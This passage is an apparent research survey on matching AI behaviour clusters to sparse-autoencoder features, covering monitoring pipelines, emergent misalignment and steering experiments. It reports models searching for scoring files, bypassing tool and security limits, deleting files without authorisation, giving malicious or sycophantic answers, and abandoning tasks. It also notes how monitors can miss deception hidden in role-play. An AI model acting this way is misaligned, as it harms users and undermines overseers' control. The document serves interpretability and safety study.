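On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features changed less from token to token than those of a comparable SAE, and reconstruction was about as good. The high-level features also made it easier to recover the subject of a question. Bhalla and colleagues then applied them to pairs of replies in which people had marked the one they preferred. Features for formal language and quotations were stronger in the rejected replies, which led the researchers to notice that these replies were usually longer. This is useful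 for a provider to know, because length could easily create a false match between a feature and a behaviour.

Temporal features still have a strength on each token, so they can show where in a session something changes. They can also stay active too long. When the researchers joined several unrelated texts, some features from an earlier text stayed active in a later one, perhaps because the model itself retains the earlier context. The training loss discourages high-level features from changing quickly, so it suits behaviours that persist, such as a warm tone, better than brief ones. An assistant's decision to stop, for example, may take only a few tokens.

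## Mappings that start from features

Once each turn has one number per feature, a provider can go through the dictionary and group conversations by feature. These groups may span topics in ways that text clustering misses. The provider can check whether the conversations in a group share a behaviour, but it can't use the groups to calculate coverage, because each one is defined by a feature and so always has a match.

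### Features as a description of text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes texts by the features they activate in a single "reader" model, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 50, which the interpretability company Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers run each text through the model and keep each feature's maximum activation over the tokens, which gives a vector of 65,536 numbers that they call an SAE embedding. Most of these numbers have a label that says what they represent, unlike the individual numbers in an ordinary text embedding, which have no readable meaning.

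Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the features. They suggest that others may be missing because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. A provider using this SAE might therefore find no match for a cluster of harmful replies even if the model represents the behaviour clearly. Goodfire's service also accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, about a tenth of a 20,000-token coding session.

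To find what distinguishes one collection of texts from several others, the researchers compute for each feature $i$

$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{target}} - \max_{d}\, p_i^{(d)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of texts in which the feature fires and $d$ runs over the other collections. If the collections are different models' answers to the same prompts, only the model changes, so any difference that holds up is a behaviour of the model.

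One study compared xAI's Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. A language model relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every hypothesis against every answer. Grok-4 asked for more context or clarification 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. It also offered further help at the end of its answers 46 points more often.

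In two baselines that used no features, a language model compared the answers to each prompt, then either summarised or clustered the differences. The clustering baseline also found Grok-4's offers of further help, with nearly the same gap of 46 points, but its other findings were weaker. Among the hypotheses about Grok-4 that the judge confirmed with a difference of more than one point, the average difference was 33 points for the SAE method, 15 for clustering and 11 for summarising. For the comparisons between many models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens and the baselines used 25 to 28 million. In the two-way comparisons, the baselines used closer to twice as many tokens as the SAE method. These totals combine tokens from models with different prices, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

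The SAE method did not consistently outperform direct comparison by an LLM when Jiang and colleagues tested both on known differences between texts. One test used 500 chat responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones, and the other used film descriptions with genre labels. GPT-5 scored how well the top features described the known difference, from 0 to 1. The features scored 0.80 for tone and 0.75 for genre. When GPT-5 instead read both collections and described the main difference in a sentence, its descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.90. Some of the top features were only indirectly related to the known difference. For texts in an "organised" tone, one was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content".

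All of this reaches only grade one, because the judge checked the hypotheses on the same answers the researchers had used to choose the features, rather than on a held-out set.

### Clustering by manner instead of subject

Because the features have labels, an analyst can choose which properties of the texts to cluster by. Jiang and colleagues keep only the features whose labels resemble a phrase such as "step by step reasoning" and mark each as present or absent in each text. They measure the similarity of two texts as the number of features they share divided by the number present in either, then cluster the texts using these similarities.

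The first test used 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. Filtering the SAE embeddings recovered each of these four properties, while ordinary embeddings kept producing topic clusters. The second test compared three ways of clustering 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. One baseline was an embedding model that takes instructions, which was told to represent the reasoning style.

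| Method | Cluster | Accuracy | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | Time, distance and speed | 42% | −16.0 |
| Ordinary embedding | Costs and purchases | 94% | −45.9 |
| Ordinary embedding | Counting objects | 98% | −22.4 |
| Embedding with instruction | Time and duration | 52% | −15.0 |
| Embedding with instruction | Financial problems | 98% | −40.1 |
| Embedding with instruction | Counting objects | 88% | −21.6 |
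| Filtered SAE embedding | "First" and "then" | 75% | −2.4 |
| Filtered SAE embedding | "So" and "since" | 55% | −4.2 |
| Filtered SAE embedding | Direct solutions | 73% | −4.3 |

Accuracy is the share of a cluster's texts that a language model assigns back to it using only the cluster descriptions. The z-score measures how much better the cluster separates from the other texts in the ordinary embedding than a random group would. The scores near zero mean the SAE clusters look almost random in that embedding, so it would have been unlikely to produce them.

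This result is useful for a census of behaviour because Clio's clusters mostly followed subject matter. If a provider filtered for features about persistence and failure, its abandoned coding sessions might group together regardless of programming language. But the SAE clusters are less distinct than the best topic clusters, and two of the three depend on connecting words. People also wrote the GSM8K solutions, so the experiment shows that texts can be grouped by manner, but not that the groups are behaviours of a model. Jiang and colleagues caution that SAEs are not trained to give similar texts similar features.

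### Correlated features and a learned phrase

Another use of the same embeddings is to look for pairs of features that occur together more often than expected. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

The fraction inside the upper logarithm is the lift. NPMI is 0 if the two features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. The error-message feature and the cluster of abandoned sessions, which have a lift of 8.3, would have an NPMI of 0.53. The researchers keep only pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

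They tested the method by hiding artificial patterns in ordinary text, such as Croatian passages full of emojis. Relevant pairs were among the candidates even when the planted texts made up 1% of the collection or less. A language model that read the texts in batches of 1,000 was unreliable. With 1% planted, it found the Croatian pattern in only one of ten batches, but found a pattern of baseball rules written in slang in all ten. The comparison is a little uneven, because the language model could name at most ten correlations per batch, while the SAE method produced a longer list for a person to search.

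Jiang and colleagues studied 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with features for "hope" in the responses, which contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to add this sentence to its answers, mainly for problems that had several parts and mentioned a character, and even for some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, never added it.

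This goes further than the comparison with Grok-4, because the researchers changed the prompts and saw the behaviour change. It still doesn't reach grade three, because they never changed a feature's strength. The features led to an explanation based on training data and prompts, and finding it didn't require looking inside Tulu-3. A provider may well be satisfied with such an explanation, but should list it separately from internal explanations in a crosswalk.

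### Reader model and subject model

In all of these experiments, the features belong to Llama 3.3 70B, the reader model. The answers came from Grok-4 or another subject model, whose activations nobody examined. If GPT-5 had written one of Grok-4's answers word for word, Llama's features would have had the same strengths. The features describe the text, much as the text labels in the Gemini project did, but with a fixed vocabulary that Llama's SAE learned in advance.

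Suppose Llama has a feature that fires whenever an answer asks the user for clarification. Grok-4 may ask because it represents the request as ambiguous, or because its training rewarded closing questions regardless of the request. Llama's feature would fire on Grok-4's answer in both cases. Amplifying the feature would change what Llama writes but have no effect on Grok-4. A reader model's features can therefore pass grades one and two for another model's behaviour, but not grade three or four.

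The reader model can still be the right choice. It is the only way for a researcher without access to the subject's weights to use features, and using the same reader for several models allows comparisons between them even when their own dictionaries have nothing in common. The results may also provide a clean set of examples for a later search inside the subject. But it would be a mistake to count these matches towards the share of the subject's behaviour that interpretability has explained inside the subject.

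*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, applies the same Goodfire SAE to the layer 50 activations of the model under investigation. Researchers run the model on 50 prompts and keep the 50 strongest features on each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards features that concern only syntax and positions whose active features don't fit together. An auditing agent receives the remaining features as clues. Because these features come from the model under investigation, the agent's hypotheses could in principle lead to an intervention on that model.

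A provider can do the same with its logs. If it still has the full context of a conversation, including the system prompt and any hidden reasoning, it can rerun the text through the same version of the model and recover essentially the activations behind the original reply. If it has only the visible messages, or only a newer version of the model, it would have to use a reader instead.

### Monitoring transcripts for chosen concepts

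Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a pipeline that applies features to the model's own transcripts on a large scale to look for worrying behaviour during training. The SAE reads activations about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, an automated process built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find the relevant features. The researchers also added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

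The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For each feature, they flagged transcripts where its maximum activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts, and the researchers removed clusters in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

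In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. In another, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as the model worked around the limits of its tools. In a third, a faulty exercise asked the model to delete files but gave it no way to do so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it considered this. In the text alone, this looks like a reasonable workaround, so a reader could easily miss what the feature adds. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes might teach the model to ignore restrictions it recognised. As with other feature labels, though, "guilt" may not accurately describe what was active.

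With a threshold of 1%, the pipeline is good at finding examples of a behaviour but measures its frequency poorly. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 10,000 and its feature exceeds the threshold every time. In a million transcripts, the feature flags about 10,000, of which 100 show the behaviour, so its precision is 1%. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of transcripts, the threshold can catch at most a fifth of those transcripts. With 50 features that each flag 1% of transcripts independently, the pipeline would flag about 40% of all transcripts for at least one feature. Long transcripts are also more likely to exceed the threshold because the pipeline uses each feature's maximum activation.

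Reviewing only flagged transcripts also leaves recall unknown. To measure how often the model searches for scoring files while the manipulation feature is inactive, researchers would have to find those episodes by other means. The published examples therefore don't quite establish grade one for the natural behaviours, although the contrasting texts do establish it for the concepts. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic tests features related to destructive actions by intervening on them.

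A list of concepts chosen in advance also limits what the pipeline can find, though it can still find some behaviours that are not on the list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published seven weeks later, describes the same method. Features for distress led to transcripts in which the model kept switching between candidate answers, or settled on one and then failed to give it. Switching answers was not a listed concept, but the pipeline found it because distress features happened to be active too. Anthropic had already documented this behaviour in an earlier model. A polite early farewell after five failed tests might activate none of the listed concepts, in which case the pipeline would miss it at any threshold.

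For Opus 4.8, the monitored transcripts still came from post-training, not customers' conversations. Anthropic did measure internal signals in real use, comparing how strongly the model represented simulated coding sessions and employees' actual sessions as tests. But it used three directions built from contrasting prompts, without an SAE, and did not group the sessions by behaviour. It also piloted a mapping from behaviour to features, giving a Claude-based investigator transcripts already flagged for concerning behaviour and tools for searching the transcripts' features.

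Moving the monitoring to deployment would require at least a new calibration set. Ordinary users ask for crime novels, summaries of fraud trials and help with security coursework. Such requests could easily fill the top 1% for deception or unsafe behaviour, leaving little room for cases where the model itself deceives someone.

### Reading about a concept and acting on it

The clusters that Anthropic removed illustrate a general difficulty. A model needs some representation of deception to follow a news story about a fraudster, to write dialogue for one, and perhaps to deceive. An SAE may well learn a single feature for all three uses. The label "deception" would then be accurate, but a transcript that activates the feature could contain any of the three.

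The coding assistant has the same problem. A feature labelled "giving up" might fire when a user writes that she gave up on a bug, when the assistant writes a story about a climber who turns back, or when the assistant itself stops work. Counting only activations on tokens the assistant writes would exclude the first case but not the second. It would also miss any activation while the model reads the last error message, just before it starts its farewell message.

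Anthropic used Claude to separate these cases by clustering their text. The resulting match depends on both a feature and a reader's judgement, and a provider should measure what each contributes. Suppose that of 100 transcripts flagged by the feature, 60 only mention deception, 25 are fiction and 15 show the model deceiving someone. The feature's precision is 15%. A perfect filter would raise precision to 100%, but that improvement would come from the filter. To measure the feature's contribution, the provider can run the same filter on 100 randomly chosen transcripts. If it finds one case of deception there, the feature has made the search 15 times more efficient, which is valuable even though the feature alone is a poor detector.

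Filtering by text can also discard the cases that matter most. If a model misleads a user under cover of a role-play, Claude may put the transcript in a cluster of fiction, and the researchers would drop the whole cluster. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's methods, argues that many of the evaluators come from the same model family as the model under evaluation, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies here because Claude sorts Claude's transcripts. A simple check would be to have people read a random sample of the discarded clusters.

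Some features do seem to follow a behaviour itself rather than descriptions of it. Jiang and colleagues also used SAE embeddings to search for texts with a given property, and one of their queries was "model stuck in repetitive loop". An ordinary embedding returned a text *about* loops, while the SAE method returned one that kept repeating the same few words of French. Llama's dictionary has a feature whose label almost exactly matches the query. Over six collections of 10,000 texts each, the SAE method matched or beat the ordinary search methods on queries of this kind, and it did best on chat responses and other text similar to the SAE's training data. Repetition is an easy case, though, because it is visible in the words. With deception or giving up, the act and a description of it can be worded much more similarly.

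### What benchmarks leave untested

A provider can also ask which features a collection of texts never activates. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, apply this idea to tests of language models. They ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the features of an SAE on its layer 19. For feature $c$ in benchmark $b$, they calculate

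$$\chi_{\text{bench}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i} \bar{f}_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{F}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i} \bar{f}_{c',i}}, \qquad \chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i} m_i\, \bar{f}_{c,i}}{\sum_{i} \bar{f}_{c,i}}$$

where $\bar{f}_{c,i}$ is the feature's mean strength over the tokens of question $i$, $F$ is the number of features, and $m_i$ is the model's score on the question, between 0 and 1. The first quantity compares a feature's activity with that of the average feature. The second is the model's average score, with more weight on questions where the feature is strong. If a feature has strengths 2, 1 and 0 on three questions and the model gets only the first wrong, the feature's score is 1/3, although the model answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

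Bohacek and colleagues count 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, as missing because they had less than 0.7% of the average activity when averaged over the ten benchmarks. Individual benchmarks missed far more, with all but one missing at least 30% of the features. Some of these gaps are expected, since a maths test doesn't need to cover football. But other missing features seemed relevant to a test's purpose. For example, a benchmark of social reasoning never noticeably activated a feature for instructions about how someone should behave. The features missing from all ten benchmarks included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which is close to the behaviour that set Grok-4 apart.

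The model scored worst on features such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, and best on features for coding and for expressing a commitment to help. Bohacek and colleagues interpret this as a weakness at refusing and setting boundaries, in line with earlier findings about sycophancy. That interpretation is doubtful because they measure feature strengths on the question's tokens, before the model has answered, so a feature can reflect what the model is reading rather than what it is doing. A low score for "politely rejecting requests" therefore means that the model did badly on questions whose text activates that feature, though those questions may not have required it to refuse anything. Similarly, a feature for an assistant asking for more information might be missing because test questions rarely contain an assistant doing so.

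The scores were stable when the researchers dropped a random fifth of the questions and repeated the analysis 100 times, with standard deviations of 0.014 for the model's scores and 0.025 for the benchmark scores. They also analysed Llama's results with features from the smaller Gemma 2 2B and reached similar conclusions, which suggests that the method works with a reader model. But if another model's features do about as well, the findings probably reflect the questions more than Llama's internal processing. The link between features and errors is grade one, with no held-out test or intervention.

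The method could be more useful to a provider that analysed the assistant's turns in its logs as well as in its tests. Features that are common in the logs but missing from the tests would point to conversations worth reading, and perhaps to behaviours nobody has thought to evaluate. The provider would still find only behaviours that the SAE has features for. If the SAE has no feature for abandoning a task, the comparison won't show that the tests miss this behaviour, however often it occurs in the logs.

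## Mappings that start from a behaviour

A provider can also search in the other direction, from the 200 sessions in the cluster "abandons a task after repeated errors" to the features behind them. The best test of a feature is to change its strength and see whether the behaviour changes, but each test requires generating and grading new text. Testing two million features on 100 continuations each would take 200 million continuations. Researchers therefore shortlist features using a score that takes little compute, and intervene only on those.

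### Comparing a model before and after training

One possible score is how much a feature's strength changes when the behaviour appears. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this score in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study models that give malicious answers about other subjects after fine-tuning (further training) on bad advice about one. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank.

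The researchers had an SAE with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation at every token, and had another model grade the answers. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models against these directions made them less misaligned, so the links reach grade three.

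Of the ten, the feature with the strongest effect is a "toxic persona" feature, which responds in ordinary web text to the speech of morally questionable characters. It ranked tenth by increase in strength, while the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. Six of the ten fell outside the top 100, so the increase was only a loose guide to a feature's effect. The researchers never steered with features ranked below 1,000.

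No single feature covered the whole behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues also measured how often each fine-tuned model showed each kind of misbehaviour, and none of these profiles matched the profile of any one feature. A crosswalk would have to link a cluster called "malicious answers" to several features and note which part of the cluster each one covers.

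The toxic persona feature's activation also rose before misaligned answers appeared. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Early warning may be the feature's most useful function, but a provider that counted every activation without visible misbehaviour as a false alarm would rate the feature lower for it.

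A shortlist of features that became stronger during fine-tuning leaves out features that matter because they weakened. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the 1,000 features that weakened most during the same kind of fine-tuning. The one that weakened most normally activates strongly on the marker that opens each assistant turn. Amplifying it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the fine-tuned models and left their answers coherent. But suppressing features of this kind in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so OpenAI describes them as protective.

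Similarly, the coding assistant might give up because a feature for persistence has stopped activating. That feature would be rare in the abandoned sessions and have a lift below 1, so a provider that searched only for high lift would discard it.

### Comparing two completions of one prompt

Ranking features by how much they change between models requires two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without it. A provider usually has one model that sometimes shows the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) developed latent attribution, a score for that situation ("latent" is another word for "feature").

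Take a prompt and a completion $C$ that shows the behaviour. Let $L$ be the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $C$. A feature with direction $d_i$ contributes to $C$ if removing it would increase the loss. Removing it here means replacing the part of the activation $a_t$ that lies along $d_i$ with the average value over many prompts, where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation:

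$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L\left(a_t \cdot d_i \leftarrow \bar{a} \cdot d_i\right) - L\left(a_t \cdot d_i\right)$$

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. A first-order Taylor expansion needs only the gradient $g_t$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation at token $t$ changes:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

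The first bracket measures how sensitive the completion is to the feature's direction, and the second measures how far the activation is from average along that direction. A feature scores highly only when both are large. A feature that could cause the behaviour but is at its average level on this prompt scores zero, which suits a provider looking for the features that influenced the completions in its logs.

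Suppose the activation has a value of 6 along some feature's direction, compared with an average of 1, and the gradient along it is −0.02. The score is 0.1, so removing the feature would make the completion roughly 10% less likely. The feature might merely help the model to write English, however. The researchers therefore calculate the score again for a completion $C'$ of the same prompt without the behaviour, and subtract. If the gradient for $C'$ is −0.018, its score is 0.09 and the difference is only 0.01. Since both completions follow the same prompt, the activations are identical and only the gradients differ:

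$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\left((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\right)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

The researchers average this difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of completions, then shortlist the 100 features with the largest averages.

For the coding assistant, the prompt could be a session up to the fifth failed test, with a polite farewell as one completion and another attempt as the other. The comparison controls for topic, language and every earlier error, because the two completions share them. The method could also pick up a feature that is active while the model reads the last error message, before any farewell begins. But because the scores come from the prompt's tokens, a feature that first becomes active during the farewell gets no score. The provider would also need sessions from which the model sometimes gives up and sometimes carries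 on. If it always gives up after a certain kind of error, there is no second completion to compare. Both completions should come from the model itself, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out, so a provider couldn't use replies from an older model.

They tried the method on two behaviours. The first was emergent misalignment again, in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable completions. The second was undesirable validation, in which a model endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't, with 148 pairs. For each behaviour, they steered with each of the 100 shortlisted features, either to suppress the behaviour in the model that had it or to produce it in another that didn't. They then did the same with the 100 features whose strength differed most between the two models.

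Attribution did better in both cases and in both directions. More of its features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The steering tests used newly sampled completions, so this is good evidence for the shortlist. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because attribution used examples already sorted by behaviour, whereas the older score compared two models that may differ in many other ways. A provider with sorted examples could also rank features by how much their strength differs between the two kinds of completion, and comparing attribution with that ranking would be more informative.

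The same feature came first on both shortlists. Steering with it also produced the largest increase in each behaviour, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. These figures are apparently percentage points, since the model had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering. GPT-5 described the texts that activate the feature as long, often emotionally charged political argument, but the answers it produces as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers named it the "provocative" feature after its effects. A provider that only compared its cluster names with labels taken from example texts would probably not have linked political argument to validating a user's mistaken beliefs.

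If both behaviours were clusters in a crosswalk, this one feature would match both, and coverage by count would rise by two. But the feature might not help tell the two apart, in which case anyone using the crosswalk to decide which behaviour a session shows would need other features as well.

The first-order estimate can also miss features when either of two would cause the behaviour on its own. If both are active and either is enough to make the assistant give up, both gradients are close to zero and neither feature reaches the shortlist. A common improvement is to average the gradient over several points between the original and replacement values, but this still changes one feature at a time, so the other would still cause the behaviour at every point.

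### Destructive actions in coding sessions

Both of OpenAI's case studies used models with deliberately chosen faults and prompts meant to bring them out. Anthropic used data much closer to a provider's logs. Besides the monitoring pipeline, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a study of sessions in which Anthropic staff had used the model in Claude Code, a coding tool. An earlier version of the model had sometimes carried out hard-to-reverse operations that the user had not authorised, such as deleting files.

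Researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue again from that point. This lets them use a single incident to measure how often the model acts destructively, with and without an intervention. The rate doesn't reflect ordinary use, because they chose transcripts in which the model had already acted destructively.

They then steered the model with a large panel of candidates. The panel included SAE features whose labels looked relevant, and also emotion vectors and persona vectors, which are directions for a particular emotion or character trait and do not come from the SAE's dictionary. Three groups of candidates had reliable effects:

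| Group | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful characters | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Making a model more relaxed made it more destructive. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion leads the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad. When the model stops to think, it usually notices the risk.

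The researchers also checked the same vectors in sessions they had not steered. Vectors for positive emotions were stronger before a destructive action than before a harmless pause for thought in similar transcripts, while those for negative emotions and a careful character were weaker. The links therefore pass grade one, with some control for context, as well as grade three. However, because the comparison is between acting destructively and pausing to think, the vectors might only control whether the model pauses, and the same pattern might appear before a quick, safe edit. Adding turns from sessions in which the model acted at once and did no harm would help to separate the two explanations.

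All three groups consist of emotion or persona vectors. A provider that measured coverage by SAE features alone would have recorded no match for this behaviour, even though the researchers had found internal directions that change it. The result also depends on the panel, because the researchers chose its SAE features by their labels. Latent attribution could have scored every feature in the dictionary before anyone read a label.

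Individual SAE features did seem informative in single transcripts. In one session where the model kept looking for a way past a missing permission, a feature for persisting after failure fired after each error, alongside features for falling back on another method and for changing approach. Anthropic only speculates that a drive to finish the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk in that session. Of the published features, these are the closest to the coding assistant's problem. If the provider's own model has a feature for persistence, it would be worth checking whether it weakens before the assistant gives up.

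Steering with SAE features also produced a result that complicates the test for grade three. When the researchers amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code in the same session, the model became *less* likely to continue its risky search. At moderate strength, it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the risky behaviour, but in this case the model no longer considered the risky method and tried ordinary ones. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification led to refusals.

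Anthropic proposes that such a feature represents both the act and the fact that it is bad. On this account, slight amplification makes the model consider the act, and strong amplification makes it refuse. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, which supports this explanation, although even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Whatever the explanation, a provider that amplified the feature at only one strength could conclude that it prevents risky actions, and one that only suppressed it could conclude that it causes them. A crosswalk should therefore record the effect at several strengths in both directions, along with what the model did instead.

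The researchers also compared versions of the model from different stages of post-training and found that the effects of individual features had often changed. They found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its strength had shifted. This counts against shortlisting features by change in strength, which worked in the persona study after a short, narrow fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing had expected such shortlists to do worse after broader training. Because a feature's effects can change during training, a crosswalk built for one version of a model may be wrong for the next, even if the provider keeps the same dictionary.

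In some cases the researchers could explain a behaviour more easily by searching the training data for key phrases or commands, and they found examples that had reinforced it.

### From automatic clusters to circuits

People had already noticed all the behaviours described so far. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to start instead from clusters that a program had found, using Pythia-70M, a very small research model. Its circuits are networks of connected SAE features that the researchers estimate caused an output. Like attribution graphs, the circuits include error nodes for whatever the SAEs fail to capture.

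The researchers took text from the Pile, a large public collection, and kept the places where the model had confidently predicted the correct next token. They left out cases where the model could have copied a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. They represented each remaining place in several ways, including by raw activations, SAE features, the features' estimated effects on the prediction, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. For most of these representations, they clustered 8,192 examples and chose the number of clusters that produced the most clusters with more than one example. For the weight gradients, they used 100,000 examples, compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers and applied k-means.

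For each cluster, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's loss on the next token. They used an approximation similar to latent attribution, but averaged the gradient over ten points. They then added up each feature's effects across the tokens of an example, averaged these sums over the examples in the cluster, and kept the features with the largest effects. The procedure ran almost without human help and produced thousands of circuits.

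The researchers annotated two of these clusters in full, one where the model continues a numbered sequence and one where it predicts "to" before a verb. Each looked like a single behaviour but combined different mechanisms. For the numbers, the model used general features for "the next item" and narrow ones that recognise a particular repeated pattern. For "to", one mechanism handled phrases such as "excited to" and another handled phrases such as "asked us to". If even clusters based on the model's internal state can mix mechanisms, clusters based on conversation summaries probably do so more often.

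Marks and colleagues leave the evaluation of these clusters and circuits as an open problem, so the thousands of circuits are not thousands of confirmed explanations. They did evaluate circuits for grammatical tasks that they had set up by hand. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit $C$ varies normally and everything outside it is fixed at its average:

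$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score on the task, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything fixed at its average. On new examples of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. But for one version of the task, the researchers raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to annotate, and the 86 nodes that remained had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

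Their most convincing result also concerns a behaviour they chose themselves. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. Its circuit had 67 features. The researchers read these, judged that 55 had nothing to do with the profession, and removed them. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement between the classifier's answers and the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. So a group of features that people can interpret can account for a behaviour well enough to correct it, at least in a small classifier.

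The automatic clusters are very different from a census of deployed behaviour. Each one groups single-token predictions, and only those the model got right, so its mistakes are excluded. The clusters are also built from the model's internals, in one version from the SAE features themselves. They are therefore largely dependent on the features, which makes a match between the two less informative.

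### A graph for one prompt and a graph for a cluster

Attribution graphs for larger models are more detailed than these circuits, but each describes only one prompt. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated a success rate of about a quarter for their own graphs. At that rate, the provider's 200 abandoned sessions would yield about 50 useful graphs, and probably fewer, because a 20,000-token session is much harder to trace than a short prompt. The successes would also be the easier cases, so the mechanisms found in them might not be typical of the cluster. The turn-level graphs of Der and colleagues make a long conversation more manageable, but each still describes only one conversation.

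The obvious way to get a graph for a cluster is to average over its members, but the result can be misleading. Suppose a feature that represents a nearly full context makes a farewell more likely in half of the sessions and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so it disappears from the graph. Or suppose the assistant gives up in some sessions because it identifies a library as the problem and in others because it is running out of context. The averaged graph contains both paths at reduced strength, so a reader could easily conclude that they work together, although no session contains both.

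*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) computes circuits both for single prompts and as averages over many. According to the paper, these circuits capture some spurious correlations, and some paths appear to run from effect to cause because the method assumes that causes always sit in earlier layers. It would be safer for the provider to trace a random sample of sessions separately and count how often each feature or path recurs.

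Even for one prompt, a graph can be wrong about which features an intervention will affect. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined this for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest encoder scores. For example, if an SAE keeps two features and the three highest scores are 5.0, 1.2 and 1.1, an intervention that raises the third score by 0.2 makes the third feature replace the second, and the third feature's strength jumps from 0 to 1.3. A feature's margin is the distance its score must move to change the selection, and in this example a move of just over 0.1 is enough.

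A standard attribution graph misses such jumps because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention. Suppose feature $j$ at the next layer has the encoder score $p_j$, and the graph predicts that an intervention will change this score by $c_j$. The standard graph then predicts the new strength

$$s_j = \begin{cases} p_j + c_j & \text{if feature } j \text{ was active before} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

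and Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts

$$s_j = \begin{cases} p_j + c_j & \text{if this sum is positive and in the new top } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margin graph uses the same first-order prediction but selects the top $k$ again afterwards.

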